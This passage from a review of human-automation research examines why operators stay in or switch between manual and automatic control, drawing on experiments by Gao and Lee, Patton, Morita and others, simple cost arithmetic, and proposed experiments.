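One possible explanation is a preference for the existing state, often called status quo bias. Imagine an operator with no threshold who adds a bonus of 0.27 to whichever mode is running, only because it is running. This operator switches from automatic to manual control when P + 0.27 falls below zero, and from manual to automatic when P − 0.27 rises above zero. A threshold of 0.27 produces exactly the same rules, so no fit to the record of modes, however close, could distinguish a careful operator who uses a threshold from one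 who simply prefers the current mode.

Another reason is the effort of choosing. To compare the modes, an operator has to remember how the other one did and estimate how it would do now, all while keeping the pump running. They may put this off and go a long time without considering which mode they prefer. They aren't necessarily attached to the current mode, and might switch readily if a colleague asked which one they wanted. In the log, this looks like a threshold for switching that disappears whenever something prompts a decision.

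The remaining candidate is the cost of the switch itself, which Kirlik's helicopter crews faced whenever they engaged the autopilot. Here the operator can be entirely right to stay put, and simple arithmetic shows when. Let the other mode be better by g points a minute, let a switch cost c points, and let the task last M minutes. An operator who switches at minute t collects the gain for the M − t minutes that are left, so switching pays only if

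g(M − t) > c, which means t < M − c/g.

Suppose a task lasts 20 minutes, the other mode earns 1 more point a minute than the current one, and switching loses 6 points (c = 6). Switching after minute 14 then lowers the total score, so an operator who notices at minute 15 that the other mode is better should stay in the current one. Training that makes switching easier would lower c, so switching would remain worthwhile until later in the task.

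That calculation assumes the operator knows which mode is better. Suppose instead that the other mode is better by 1 point a minute with probability 0.65, and otherwise worse by the same amount. The expected gain is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points a minute, or 6 points over the full 20 minutes, which only matches the 6 points lost by switching. An operator who had to commit to the change would therefore never expect a net gain from it.

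Being allowed to switch back alters this. Say that one minute in the other mode is enough to learn whether it is better, and that returning costs another 6 points. With R minutes left, trying it is worth

0.65R − 0.35 × (1 + 6) − 6 = 0.65R − 8.45

points on average. This is positive as long as more than 13 minutes remain, so trying the other mode pays until minute 7 and not afterwards. A sensible operator in this position experiments early, if at all, and then stays with the result. Their log would show a decision in the opening minutes followed by a long run in one mode, and it would contain no error. The operator who never tries the other mode leaves an even simpler log and gives up 4.55 points on average, the value of the trial at minute 0.

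### Forty seconds on a moving line

In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) modelled a quicker task than running the pasteurisation plant. People had to keep a small round vehicle on a black line that scrolled down the screen and bent at random. They could steer with the arrow keys or let an automatic mode steer, and could switch between the two at any time with one press of the space bar. Some commands failed to reach the vehicle, which made it lag. Each mode's capability, the share of commands that got through, was set to one of five levels from 30 to 70 per cent, and 63 people worked for 40 seconds at each of the 25 combinations.

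People used the automatic mode more when it was more capable and when they were less capable themselves, as Gao and Lee's model would predict. But they switched between modes more often as either capability fell, and most often when both were low. Morita and colleagues graph the number of switches but don't list the counts.

The simple form of Gao and Lee's model cannot produce that result. It uses the difference CA − CM, which is zero whether both modes get 30 per cent of commands through or both get 70 per cent through, so it predicts equal amounts of switching in the two cases. People seem to have reacted to how badly the present mode was going, and not only to how it compared with the other one.

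Morita and colleagues built their model in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating perception, decisions and movements with realistic timing. Choosing and applying one rule, for example, takes 50 milliseconds. Each rule has a utility U, which moves towards the reward R that it has lately earned:

U(n) = U(n − 1) + α[R(n) − U(n − 1)].

This is the same calculation Gao and Lee use to update trust, with α = 0.2 in place of s, but this model has no threshold. In its most successful version, one utility serves as trust and another as self-confidence. The model can leave automatic control only when self-confidence is at least as high as trust, and manual control only when trust is at least as high as self-confidence. It updates only the utility of the mode in use.

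The gate explains the pattern of switches. If both modes are poor, the vehicle keeps leaving the line under automatic control, and trust falls until it reaches the level of self-confidence. The model then switches to manual, performs badly there too, and self-confidence falls. Both values keep falling, and the mode changes each time they cross. If the current mode is good, its value stays high, the gate stays shut, and the model never tests whether the other mode would be better. A tolerable first choice is therefore the most likely to last, even if it was not the best available.

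This version reproduced the share of time in automatic control closely (R² = 0.95) and the number of switches less well (R² = 0.80, with a typical error of six switches per 40-second condition). Removing the gate raised the typical error to nearly 16 switches. Even with the gate, the model switched more often than the people did. People may have needed a larger difference before they acted than the model did, and adding a threshold would build that into the model. Morita and colleagues suggest adding emotional reactions such as disappointment. Nobody has yet shown which of these additions would reduce the number of switches.

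Other experiments with the line-following task show how well people's choices tracked the two capabilities. In Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Investigation of Relationship between Complacency and Tendency to Use Automation System*, 35 students spent 44.2 per cent of their time in automatic mode and kept the vehicle on the line for 75.0 per cent of it. Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018), in *Delegation of a task to a partner*, fitted a curve to the average share of time that 20 students handed over to the automation:

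share = 100 / (1 + e^−(0.059 + 0.038A − 0.046H)),

where A is the automation's capability and H the student's own, both in per cent. The curve gives 79 per cent automatic control when A is 70 and H is 30, 42 per cent when both are 50, and 12 per cent when A is 30 and H is 70.

This smooth gradation and the all-or-none pattern in See's plant could both be true, because the curve is an average and could come from students who each kept to one mode. The number of switches in each trial would show whether they did, but Maehigashi and colleagues used those counts only to exclude one participant who changed modes far more often than everyone else. They also showed a message between trials saying that the capabilities had changed, which gave everybody a reason to reconsider their choice every 40 seconds.

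Two findings from this task do not fit easily with a model driven by the difference in capability. The two coefficients in the formula show that a given change in the student's own capability moved the average more than the same change in the automation's. Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Investigation of Calibration and Resolution in Human-Automation System Interaction*, also found that people do not react equally to changes in the two capabilities, although they used the automation adequately overall. Gao and Lee's equations could account for this if trust and self-confidence had separate values of s, which Gao and Lee assumed to be equal for simplicity.

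The other finding is harder to explain. A second group of 20 students in the 2018 experiment worked with the same program but believed their partner was another student in the room. Their choices followed the capabilities less closely. When the partner's capability was 30 and their own was 70, they handed over 27 per cent of the time according to the fitted curve, compared with 12 per cent for those who knew they were working with a machine. The capabilities were the same in both groups, so something about the supposed partner kept people in a mode that was serving them badly.

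### Observations that would separate the explanations

Since a threshold, a fondness for the existing state, reluctance to think about the choice and a real cost of switching can all leave the same record of modes, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the record changes with them. Each explanation points to a different change:

| If operators stay because… | …then this should make them switch when it helps | …and their switches should come |
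|---|---|---|
| they cannot see how the other mode is doing | a display of its performance while it is not in use | soon after the display shows an advantage |
| trust and self-confidence lag behind the plant | more time after the change | a fairly constant time after each change, wherever it falls in the task |
| choosing takes effort | a regular question: automatic or manual? | just after the question |
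| switching costs too much | a cheaper switch, or a longer task | early, with none near the end |
| they prefer the existing state | a pause in which neither mode is running, followed by a free choice | after the pause |

Asking operators to choose and pausing both modes need to be tested in separate conditions. Operators who only wanted to avoid the effort of deciding should choose well when asked, even if the current mode is still running. Operators who prefer whatever is running should still favour it when asked, but lose that preference when neither mode is running. The starting mode should be assigned at random, so that any later difference between the two groups must come from the starting mode rather than from differences between the operators.

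Predictions about the points lost by switching can be more exact. In the 20-minute task above, halving that loss from 6 points to 3 should move the last worthwhile switch from minute 14 to minute 17. If operators stop switching at the same minute regardless, the loss of points is not why they stop.

Existing experiments with the pasteurisation plant allow part of this comparison. The labour of switching cannot explain why Lee and Moray's operators worked by hand until the plant failed, whereas the hidden-mode equation describes their position well. The lag was shorter among See's operators who could hear the plant, which also points to missing information. But See's operators mostly changed modes between trials, just after a reset, and reluctance to reopen the question would produce the same pattern. Separating these two explanations would require an experiment in which the same faults grow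 during one long run without resets. Half of the operators would hear the plant, and the experimenter would ask half of each group every few minutes which mode they wanted.

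## How earlier experience shapes the first choice

In Gao and Lee's model, operators start with a preference, z, for automatic or manual control. This preference made little difference at the pasteurisation plant, where operators could watch how the plant responded and change modes at any time. It should matter more when people have to choose before the work starts and then keep to their choice, because they can rely only on earlier experience and what others have told them.

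The students in Patton's first experiment had to decide up front whether to accept or refuse an alert for a whole block of work. The results therefore show what an early decision depends on, but not whether people prefer to decide early.

### One try at each mode

The students' main job was to dispatch trucks. A truck took 19 to 29 seconds to fill, and the student then had three seconds to click a button that sent it off. The alert put the word "dispatch" over the truck in large red letters, but the student still had to click the button. For every 15 trucks, the alert missed one full truck and flagged another too early, so it was 86 per cent reliable. Meanwhile, four-letter barcodes appeared on the other half of the screen, and the student had four seconds to match each one. Patton made the matching harder in some blocks by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C.

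Patton began with 155 undergraduates and excluded five. Each student worked one block with the alert and one without it, then chose whether to use it for a third. They then repeated this sequence at the other level of difficulty. Some students started without the alert both times, and the others started with it.

Patton expected the students who began with the alert to choose it more often, because they would be more used to it. Instead, those who began with it chose it 51 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who began by hand (p = 0.04). This evidence is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 to 27 percentage points if the two groups were about equal in size, and an overall test of the experiment's four conditions found no significant difference between them (p = 0.23).

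Patton suggests that the alert's benefit stood out more to students who had already struggled without it. But these students may only have kept the mode they had last used. Those who began by hand did their second block with the alert, so it was already on when they had to choose. Those who began with the alert did their second block without it. On this reading, 65 per cent of the first group left the alert on, and 51 per cent of the second group turned it back on. Either a preference for the existing state or a reluctance to think about the choice would produce that difference.

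A third practice block would separate the two explanations. One group would work by hand, then with the alert, then by hand again, while another would start and end with the alert and work by hand in between. The first group should choose the alert more often if starting by hand leads people to choose it, and the second group should if people keep whatever they used last.

Patton's figures also show how far the students kept to their first answer when they had to choose again. Each student got a score of 0 for never choosing the alert, 0.5 for choosing it once and 1 for choosing it both times. If x is the score, x − x² equals 0.25 for a student who chose the alert once and zero for everybody else. With an average score m and a standard deviation s, the share of students who gave different answers on the two occasions is therefore

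4(m − m² − s²).

For the students who began by hand, m was 0.65 and s was 0.38, which implies that 33 per cent changed their answer when they had to choose again in the same session. For the others, m was 0.51 and s was 0.40, which implies 36 per cent. If the second answer had nothing to do with the first, about half would have changed, so the first choice had some influence on the second.

### Two order effects that disagree

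Earlier experiments had also found that order matters, but with opposite results. Patton reports that Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found in 2000 that operators had more confidence in their own performance if they did the task by hand before using automation. John Lee's dissertation had linked people's use of automation to how much their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Starting by hand should therefore make people use automation less.

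De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), in *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence, and the allocation of control*, studied people who could plan routes themselves or use an automatic planner. According to Patton, people's trust in the planner minus their confidence in their own planning was lower among those who used the planner first. Starting by hand should therefore make people use automation more.

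Patton cites both results to support the prediction that starting with automation would increase its use. The prediction follows from the first result but contradicts the second. The students chose as de Vries and colleagues' result would suggest, but their ratings don't explain why. On ten-point scales, self-confidence exceeded trust by nearly the same average amount in both groups, 1.00 points among students who began by hand and 1.03 among those who began with the alert.

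The two earlier results may both be right, since practising a task by hand can raise or lower people's confidence, depending on how well they do. In Patton's experiment, students dispatched only about 60 per cent of the trucks in time, so manual practice may have discouraged many of them. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both the order of the modes and the difficulty of the manual task, and ask for ratings before the choice.

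### Hard tasks and unskilled operators

Riley, who later wrote *Humans and Automation* with Parasuraman, ran experiments in the 1990s on when people choose to use automation. According to Patton's summary, task difficulty did not affect the choice, and people who did worse by hand were no more likely to choose automation. Their self-confidence did influence the choice, but it was a poor guide to how well they performed. Patton points out that Riley varied many things at once, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. De Vries and colleagues likewise found that people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use the planner.

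Patton's students behaved similarly. The look-alike barcodes lowered their matching accuracy from 93 to 81 per cent and their dispatching from 63 to 57 per cent. Yet 60 per cent chose the alert when the barcodes were hard and 55 per cent when they were easy, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.26). The alert helped with the trucks, though, while the added difficulty was in the barcodes. The students' confidence that they could manage the trucks without help also hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that the harder barcodes were making their dispatching worse.

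In the second experiment, Patton varied the difficulty of the task that the automation helped with. Fifty people recruited online steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which nearby ship was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted theirs or shadowed it by copying its moves. An aid outlined suspects in yellow or red, and by the end of a trial it had outlined the hostile ship 74 per cent of the time on average. Everybody did 16 trials by hand, then 16 with the aid, then 8 in which they could choose whether to use it. In those last 8 trials, the aid stayed off unless participants turned it on, and they could not change the setting after their sixth move.

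| Other ships | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Choice trials with the aid on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 63% |

Automation use rose with the number of ships, but the differences across the four levels were not significant (p = 0.13). Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest levels and found a difference (p = 0.03). A comparison chosen after the main test finds no significant difference is weak evidence until it is replicated.

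The aid raised accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points at every level of difficulty, and by almost as much with 5 ships as with 20. People who chose by how much it helped would therefore have had good reason to use it on nearly every trial, and little reason to use it more on the harder ones. But participants left it off in about 43 per cent of trials. If the average gains applied to everyone, they got about 7 fewer answers right in every 100 trials than if they had always used it.

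That estimate is probably too high. The trials with the aid came after the manual ones, so some of the gain must have come from practice. Thirteen people did worse with the aid, and if that wasn't just chance, they were right to leave it off. Some participants may also never have considered turning it on, because leaving it off required no action. Even so, the people who gained most from the aid did not clearly use it more. The correlation between gain and use was only 0.20, and the correlation between unaided accuracy and use was practically zero (0.007).

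Participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, but not whether any mistake was theirs or the aid's. To see how much the aid helped, they would have had to compare their success over two sets of 16 trials while keeping track of how many ships each trial contained. A pumping station operator has much the same difficulty when comparing last month's manual shifts with this month's automatic ones from memory.

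### Harder, or only harder by comparison

A task can also seem hard because the previous one was easy. Patton's third experiment used this idea to try to change how difficult the task seemed without changing the task itself. After exclusions, 86 people looked for the hostile ship among 15 others. Before that, one group had worked with 2 ships and the other with 28. Patton expected the first group to find 15 ships harder and therefore to turn the aid on more often.

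The groups rated the 15-ship task almost equally difficult, at 3.97 and 4.15 on a five-point scale. They also used the aid at similar rates, 73 per cent after working with 2 ships and 80 per cent after working with 28 (p = 0.20). Since the earlier task didn't change perceived difficulty as intended, the experiment can't show whether such a change would alter use. It does suggest that working on an easier or harder version of a task first has no large effect on the next choice. Patton planned the sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

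The number of ships on the screen did make a difference:

| Other ships | Rated difficulty (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Self-confidence (1–5) | Choice trials with the aid on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | 3.20 | 3.31 | 45% |
| 15 | 4.06 | 3.28 | 2.37 | 78% |
| 28 | 4.29 | 3.49 | 2.17 | 83% |

When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, self-confidence fell by nearly a point, trust barely changed, and use of the aid rose by 33 percentage points. Patton also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of turning the aid on while holding the others constant. Each extra point of self-confidence reduced the odds by about a third, and adding 13 ships roughly doubled them. Trust, rated difficulty and rated workload were not significant predictors once the model included self-confidence and the number of ships.

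This contradicts Riley's finding that difficulty doesn't matter, but the difference between 2 ships and 15 is much larger than that between easy and hard barcodes. The number of ships also affects the part of the task that the aid helps with. People seem to respond to differences in difficulty when they are obvious. It is harder to say whether they respond by the right amount, because Patton doesn't report how much the aid improved accuracy with 2 ships. If the aid added little, people were reasonable to leave it off more than half the time.

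### Ratings made after the choice

Self-confidence is the most consistent predictor of use in these experiments, though not a strong one. In the truck experiment, students who never chose the alert had the most self-confidence, followed by those who chose it once and then those who chose it both times. Trust differed only between the students who never chose the alert and the rest. In the third experiment, use correlated at −0.28 with self-confidence, 0.12 with trust and 0.32 with the difference between them (trust minus self-confidence). Even that difference accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in use. In the second experiment, the correlations of use with trust (0.25) and with the difference (0.27) fell just short of significance.

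However, participants in all three experiments gave these ratings after they had chosen. Patton used this order in the truck experiment so that questions about trust would not influence the decision. But students who chose the alert worked another block with it before rating it, while those who refused it spent that block practising by hand. The choice could therefore have changed the ratings, as it does in Gao and Lee's model, where people learn about the mode they use. Some people may also have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice. An experimenter could check by asking half of the participants for ratings before the choice and half afterwards. If the questions influence the choice, the two halves will choose differently. If the choice changes the ratings, the link between ratings and choices will be weaker in the half who gave ratings first.

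The ratings also cast doubt on the rule that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. On average, the truck students rated their self-confidence a point higher than their trust in the alert, yet they chose the alert more than half the time. The alert only added a prompt, so a student who felt sure of dispatching trucks unaided could still turn it on as a precaution and ignore it when it was wrong. A pump controller, by contrast, takes over the job, so the operator has to choose between using it and controlling the pump manually.

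The weak average correlation between trust and use in Patton's review is based mostly on whether people agreed with an aid's advice, rather than whether they turned automation on. Patton gives the average as 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another, and a simple average of the 25 correlations in the review's table is 0.15. Of these, 19 concern agreeing with advice and six concern turning automation on or leaving it off. The six come from groups of 6 to 23 people, range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average about 0.07. The highest and one of the negative values come from Muir and Moray, who tested six operators each time. With so few people, the true correlation for on-or-off choices could be anything from slightly negative to strong.

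The two kinds of decision may also depend on different attitudes. Patton describes a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which an aid was always present. Trust affected how much people relied on its advice, but self-confidence did not. People who already have the advice need only decide whether to believe it. Their view of their own ability bears more directly on the earlier decision about whether they need help at all.

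### People who have never done the task by hand

Everyone in Patton's experiments tried both modes before choosing, but many people who use automation at work or at home have never done the task without it. *Towards a Model of Automation Adoption* (McCandliss, Zish and colleagues, 2019) compared people with and without manual experience in a supervisory control task, in which a person oversees a system and steps in when necessary. One group learned a manual version before hearing that an automated one existed, and the other learned only the automated version.

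McCandliss and colleagues concluded that users need both training and experience before they can make robust predictions about whether they will adopt automation. These predictions may differ from what people do when they can use the system. Still, the finding is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would use a system they have never tried. It also suggests that a decision made before any experience probably predicts poorly what the same person would choose later, and so is a bad one to make permanent.

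People without experience of an automated system rely on what they hear about it. Patton describes a 2016 experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that a system was either more or less reliable than it really was. As participants used the system, their estimates of its reliability moved towards the true value but did not reach it. A supervisor who tells a new operator that the pump controller is useless may therefore affect the operator's choice for some time, particularly if the operator then works by hand and doesn't see how well the controller works.

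A bad start with the automation itself can have a similar effect. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with help from automation that became more or less reliable over time. People who had worked with the unreliable version had difficulty regaining trust in it, even after it improved. The researchers recommend that people start using automation only when it is reliable enough. Their evidence is about trust, not use, but people who refuse automation after a bad first week may have judged it correctly at the time, and will miss later improvements unless something prompts them to try it again.

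## Choosing among several levels of automation

Patton's participants could either have an aid or do without it. Adaptable automation also offers levels in between, so an operator who trusts a pump controller less than before can lower the automation by one level instead of taking over the whole job. If people stay in one mode because switching is too drastic, offering several levels should make them switch more.

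Most people who can choose among several levels of automation still switch rarely. Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017), in *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation*, pooled five experiments in which 154 people worked with a computer simulation of a complex work environment and could choose among up to six levels. About 95 per cent of them spent more than half of their time at one level. When participants did switch, the change was usually small. They strongly preferred the intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale.

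The figure of 95 per cent means a good deal with six levels, because someone who divided their time evenly would spend only about 17 per cent of it at each. It would mean nothing with two modes, since everybody spends at least half of the time in one of them. The small size of the changes is also informative, because an operator at the third level who picked a new one at random would move a single step only two times in five. People seem to have been adjusting an arrangement they broadly liked.

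The pooled results are good evidence that people rarely switched levels, but they don't show whether people chose a level early. Someone who tried every level first could still spend most of a long session at one.

### Keeping the same level with a worse aid

Patton bases the claim that people choose one level of automation and stay with it on a 2016 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues. Patton reports that the automation's reliability also did not affect which level people chose. In later experiments by the same group, according to Patton, reliability affected complacency, meaning overreliance on the automation, but again not the preferred level.

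An operator who keeps the same setting whether the automation is good or bad sounds like someone who has stopped paying attention. But at many intermediate levels the operator can respond to a worse aid without touching the setting. Suppose the aid gives one of two possible answers and the operator may overrule it. Let r be the share of its answers that are right, h the share of its wrong answers that the operator overrules, and f the share of its right answers that the operator overrules by mistake. The share of correct final answers is

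r(1 − f) + (1 − r)h.

This is better than leaving the aid alone only if

h/f > r/(1 − r).

When an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator improves on its score only by overruling its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. When the aid is right 60 per cent of the time, the rate need only be more than one and a half times as high. An operator who overrules 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones would lower the better aid's score from 90 to 87 per cent, but raise the worse aid's score from 60 to 78 per cent. It is therefore sensible to overrule more when reliability falls, but the recorded level of automation would stay the same.

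This may be why de Vries and colleagues found, in contrast, that people used an automatic route planner more when it was more reliable. Anyone who doubted the planner had to give it up altogether. Patton suggests instead that reliability affects trust but not self-confidence, so if people choose by the difference between the two, a change in reliability may not be enough to alter the choice. An experimenter could compare the explanations by giving two groups the same unreliable aid and letting only one group veto it. If the veto is what lets people keep using an unreliable aid, only the group without it should stop using the aid.

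### Does switching make people perform worse?

According to Patton, who cites Sauer and Chavaillaz, operators who change levels more often usually perform worse. Patton suspects that choosing a level itself hurts performance, because it takes effort and people are bad at weighing the advantages and disadvantages of automation. If so, people benefit from settling on one level and ignoring the others.

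The correlation could just as easily arise because operators change levels more often when things are going badly. Suppose one operator runs a plant with no faults, never changes level and scores 90. Another has a fault and would score 60 by staying at the original level, but changes level four times and scores 70. The changes raised the second operator's score by 10 points, but comparing the two operators would make it seem that they lowered it by 20.

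Experiments provide evidence that difficulty makes people switch. In Morita and colleagues' line-following task, the people who switched most did so when both modes were poor. The experimenters had made the modes poor in advance, so switching cannot have been the only cause of the bad steering. Frequent switching is not a sign of incompetence either, since people with long training changed levels more often than newcomers in a 1995 experiment by Harris and colleagues, cited by Patton.

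Pooling experiments can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. If everyone in an easy experiment switches twice and scores about 90, and everyone in a hard one switches six times and scores about 70, the combined data will show a strong link between switching and poor performance, even though there is no link within either experiment. An analyst therefore has to compare people who faced the same conditions.

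Skill could still explain the link between lower performance and more frequent changes of level, because weaker operators may both score lower and switch more often while looking for a level that suits them. The order of events helps a little. If performance falls before a change of level, the drop probably prompted the change. If it falls only afterwards, the change is more likely to have caused the drop, although the operator may have switched because they expected trouble.

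A replay experiment would be more convincing. Each operator who chooses freely is paired at random with a partner who meets the same faults, and the computer imposes the same changes of level on the partner at the same moments. Because the pairing is random, the partner's skill is unrelated to how often the first operator switched. If changing levels itself harms performance, partners who receive many changes should score worse than partners who receive few. If the replayed changes make no difference to the partners' scores, the original correlation came from either the effort of deciding, which only the first operator had to make, or the difficulties that led that operator to switch.

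### Chosen levels and assigned ones

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, let some people choose their level and assigned one to others. In the first experiment, 36 psychology students had to pick out short lines from long ones on a screen, and short tones from long ones in headphones. The lines lasted 125 or 250 milliseconds and the tones 200 or 250. An aid that was right 90 per cent of the time also judged each signal, and the students could choose among four levels and change as often as they liked:

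| Level | How the answer came about |
|---|---|
| 1 | The student answered alone |
| 2 | The student answered, then saw the aid's answer and could change their own |
| 3 | Level 2 for signals on the left, level 4 for signals on the right |
| 4 | The aid answered, and the student had three seconds to veto it |

Each student did one task with lines, one with tones, and finally one with both. When students worked on only one kind of signal, the aid handled the other, and they could not veto its decisions.

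Students used level 2 a great deal but spent very little time at level 3, although the two are equally near the middle of the menu. Thropp and colleagues attribute the low use of level 3 to the effort of working out a strategy for it. The preference for intermediate levels in the pooled experiments may likewise have depended more on what those levels required of people than on their place on the scale.

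The students' use of level 4 also shows how far they kept to one level. They spent an average of 30 per cent of their time there when they had one kind of signal to judge and 41 per cent when they had both, with standard deviations of 39 and 43 percentage points. The arithmetic used to recover changes of mind in Patton's truck experiment works here too. If x is the fraction of time a student spent at level 4, the average of x − x² is about 0.06 in both cases. A student anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent would contribute at least 0.16, so at most about two students in five were in that range. The rest used level 4 either less than 20 per cent of the time or more than 80 per cent. Even two in five is probably too many, because each share averages lines and tones, and a student who kept to level 4 for the lines and level 2 for the tones would come out at 50 per cent.

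The rise from 30 to 41 per cent suggests that students asked for more help when they had more to do. They made the change at the start of a new task, much as See's operators changed modes between trials. Practice or tiredness could also explain the rise, since everyone did the double task last.

Thropp and colleagues had chosen the students for their scores on a questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus attention and shift it between tasks. Half had low scores and half had high scores. The low scorers spent 44 per cent of their time at level 4 and 14 per cent at level 1, compared with 29 and 30 per cent for the high scorers. Thropp and colleagues conclude that people with less attentional control prefer more automation. This is plausible, but the difference in how the two groups distributed their time across the levels was far from statistically significant. The initial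 screening of 303 students provides firmer evidence. When asked how much computer help they would want in an imaginary task, low scorers chose 67.5 per cent on average and high scorers 61.5 per cent. That difference is small, and it is based on what people say they would do.

In the second experiment, 32 other students from the same pool did the same tasks at a level they could not change. Half got level 2 and half level 4. Thropp and colleagues measured performance by d′, which expresses how well someone tells targets from other signals, whatever their readiness to call something a target. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. For a person who is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The percentages here come from that formula and are approximate:

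| | Lines | Tones |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose their level | 1.14 (72%) | 2.16 (86%) |
| Students with an assigned level | 1.37 (75%) | 2.84 (92%) |
| The aid, if nobody overruled it | 2.56 (90%) | 2.56 (90%) |

Thropp and colleagues conclude that people performed better with an assigned level of automation. They suggest that choosing and switching levels may have taken up attention, that students may not have noticed when they needed more help, or that they may have preferred a way of working that was not the most effective.

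The comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between two experiments, with no statistical test of the difference. The figures also measure slightly different things. Those for students who chose include the answers they gave before they saw the aid's, whereas those for assigned students include only final answers. When students who chose were judging lines and tones together, their final answers about the lines had a d′ of 1.25, a little below the assigned students' 1.37.

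The assigned level also mattered a good deal. Students assigned to level 4 had a d′ of 2.27, and those assigned to level 2 had 1.77. The students who chose averaged 1.65 over lines and tones, almost as high as those assigned to level 2, even though that average included their unaided answers. Most of the advantage of assignment therefore seems to come from the half of the group assigned to level 4. Patton cites a 2022 paper by Calhoun for the opposite conclusion, that adaptable automation usually gives better performance than automation that is always present. The two results may be compatible, because free choice can give better performance than a badly chosen fixed level and still give worse performance than a good one.

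The last row of the table shows that the students who chose their own levels did worse than they could have. When they judged both kinds of signal, their final answers were right about 73 per cent of the time. Any of them could have got about 90 per cent right by selecting level 4 for the lines and not using the veto. They had been told to choose whatever levels would let them do best, they could change levels at any moment, and the aid's reliability did not vary.

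This is a failure to switch when switching would have helped. Unlike in the case of the sticking float, nothing went wrong partway through, and level 4 was the better choice for the lines from the beginning. The students may not have been able to tell, because someone who has trouble judging whether a line lasted an eighth or a quarter of a second will also have trouble judging whether the aid got it right. Many said they generally trusted their own decisions and found the aid's suggestions reassuring, which fits their heavy use of level 2. Even the students assigned to level 4, who scored about 87 per cent, would have done slightly better if they had never used the veto.

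### New orders with ninety seconds left

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, changed participants' circumstances near the end of the task, whereas the previous experiment kept them the same throughout. The participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to match missiles to missions in a simulated strike plan. Each missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission, and a good plan also covered the most important missions with the missiles most likely to hit. Participants could match them by hand or use an automatic matcher. The matcher's plan always met the equipment and warhead requirements but was usually not the best available.

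Sixteen people did two versions of the task in random order. In one, they had the full five minutes without interruption. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving participants ninety seconds to make a new plan.

People called the matcher more often in the version with new orders, where the odds of a higher number of calls were twice as great (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if 40 per cent of people had used the matcher at least once in the other version, doubled odds would mean 57 per cent in the version with new orders, with a confidence interval of 44 to 70 per cent. The number of calls did not differ significantly in the first three and a half minutes, when the two versions made the same demands.

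So people's use of automation did change within a session, but it is less certain that they changed their minds about it. The new orders put them under time pressure and also gave them a second plan to make. Somebody who always calls the matcher once per plan would call it once in the calm version and twice in the other, without reconsidering anything. Boussemart and colleagues also counted three common sequences of actions, one of which included calling the matcher, and found no significant change in how often people used them. A third version of the task, with the same new orders and five more minutes to carry them out, would separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of extra work.

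Some participants refused to use the matcher because they did not know how it worked, had heard that its plans were not the best, and thought they could do better by hand. This is close to an up-front decision in the strong sense. Most of them said that learning the matcher had not seemed worth the effort, which may have been reasonable when they expected five minutes with no new orders. Once new orders arrived, a person who needed a minute to understand the matcher would have had only thirty seconds left to benefit from it. The time to learn was during practice, which lasted until the participant felt ready. Boussemart and colleagues observed that the participants who refused the matcher seemed to suffer most from the change of orders.

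Several other participants said after the experiment that they should have used the matcher once the priorities changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the average score was not significantly lower in the hurried version. But the best score in that version supports their view. It came from a participant who trusted the matcher, called it after the new orders arrived and then changed two of its assignments by hand. This was only one person, who may have been good at the task anyway, but the result shows that ninety seconds was long enough to use the matcher well.

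These cases suggest that it is normal for people to switch rarely among several levels of automation, and that this may mostly be harmless. The evidence that people miss useful changes is weaker, and the causes seem to differ. The students judging lines probably could not see how much better the aid was, so showing them its record might have persuaded them to switch. The planners who regretted their choice knew about the matcher but did not stop to think of it. Prompting them to choose again when the new orders came in might have helped them more than any information about the matcher's quality.

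## What the choice does to situation awareness

The planners who forgot about their matcher could still see that their orders had changed. At the pumping station, a stuck float shows up only in the tank readings, and an operator who has left the controller running may not have checked them for hours. The early choice to automate may itself have lowered the operator's situation awareness.

### Freezing the simulation

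To measure situation awareness, experimenters usually stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask about the situation at that instant. They then compare the answers with the simulation's own record. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Endsley distinguishes three levels of awareness, and a pump operator might get one question on each:

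- Perception: how high is the water in the tank?
- Comprehension: is the pump running faster than that water level calls for?
- Projection: if nobody changes the pump's speed, will the water reach a limit mark in the next ten minutes?

An operator who reads the level correctly may still not realise that the pump should have slowed down by now.

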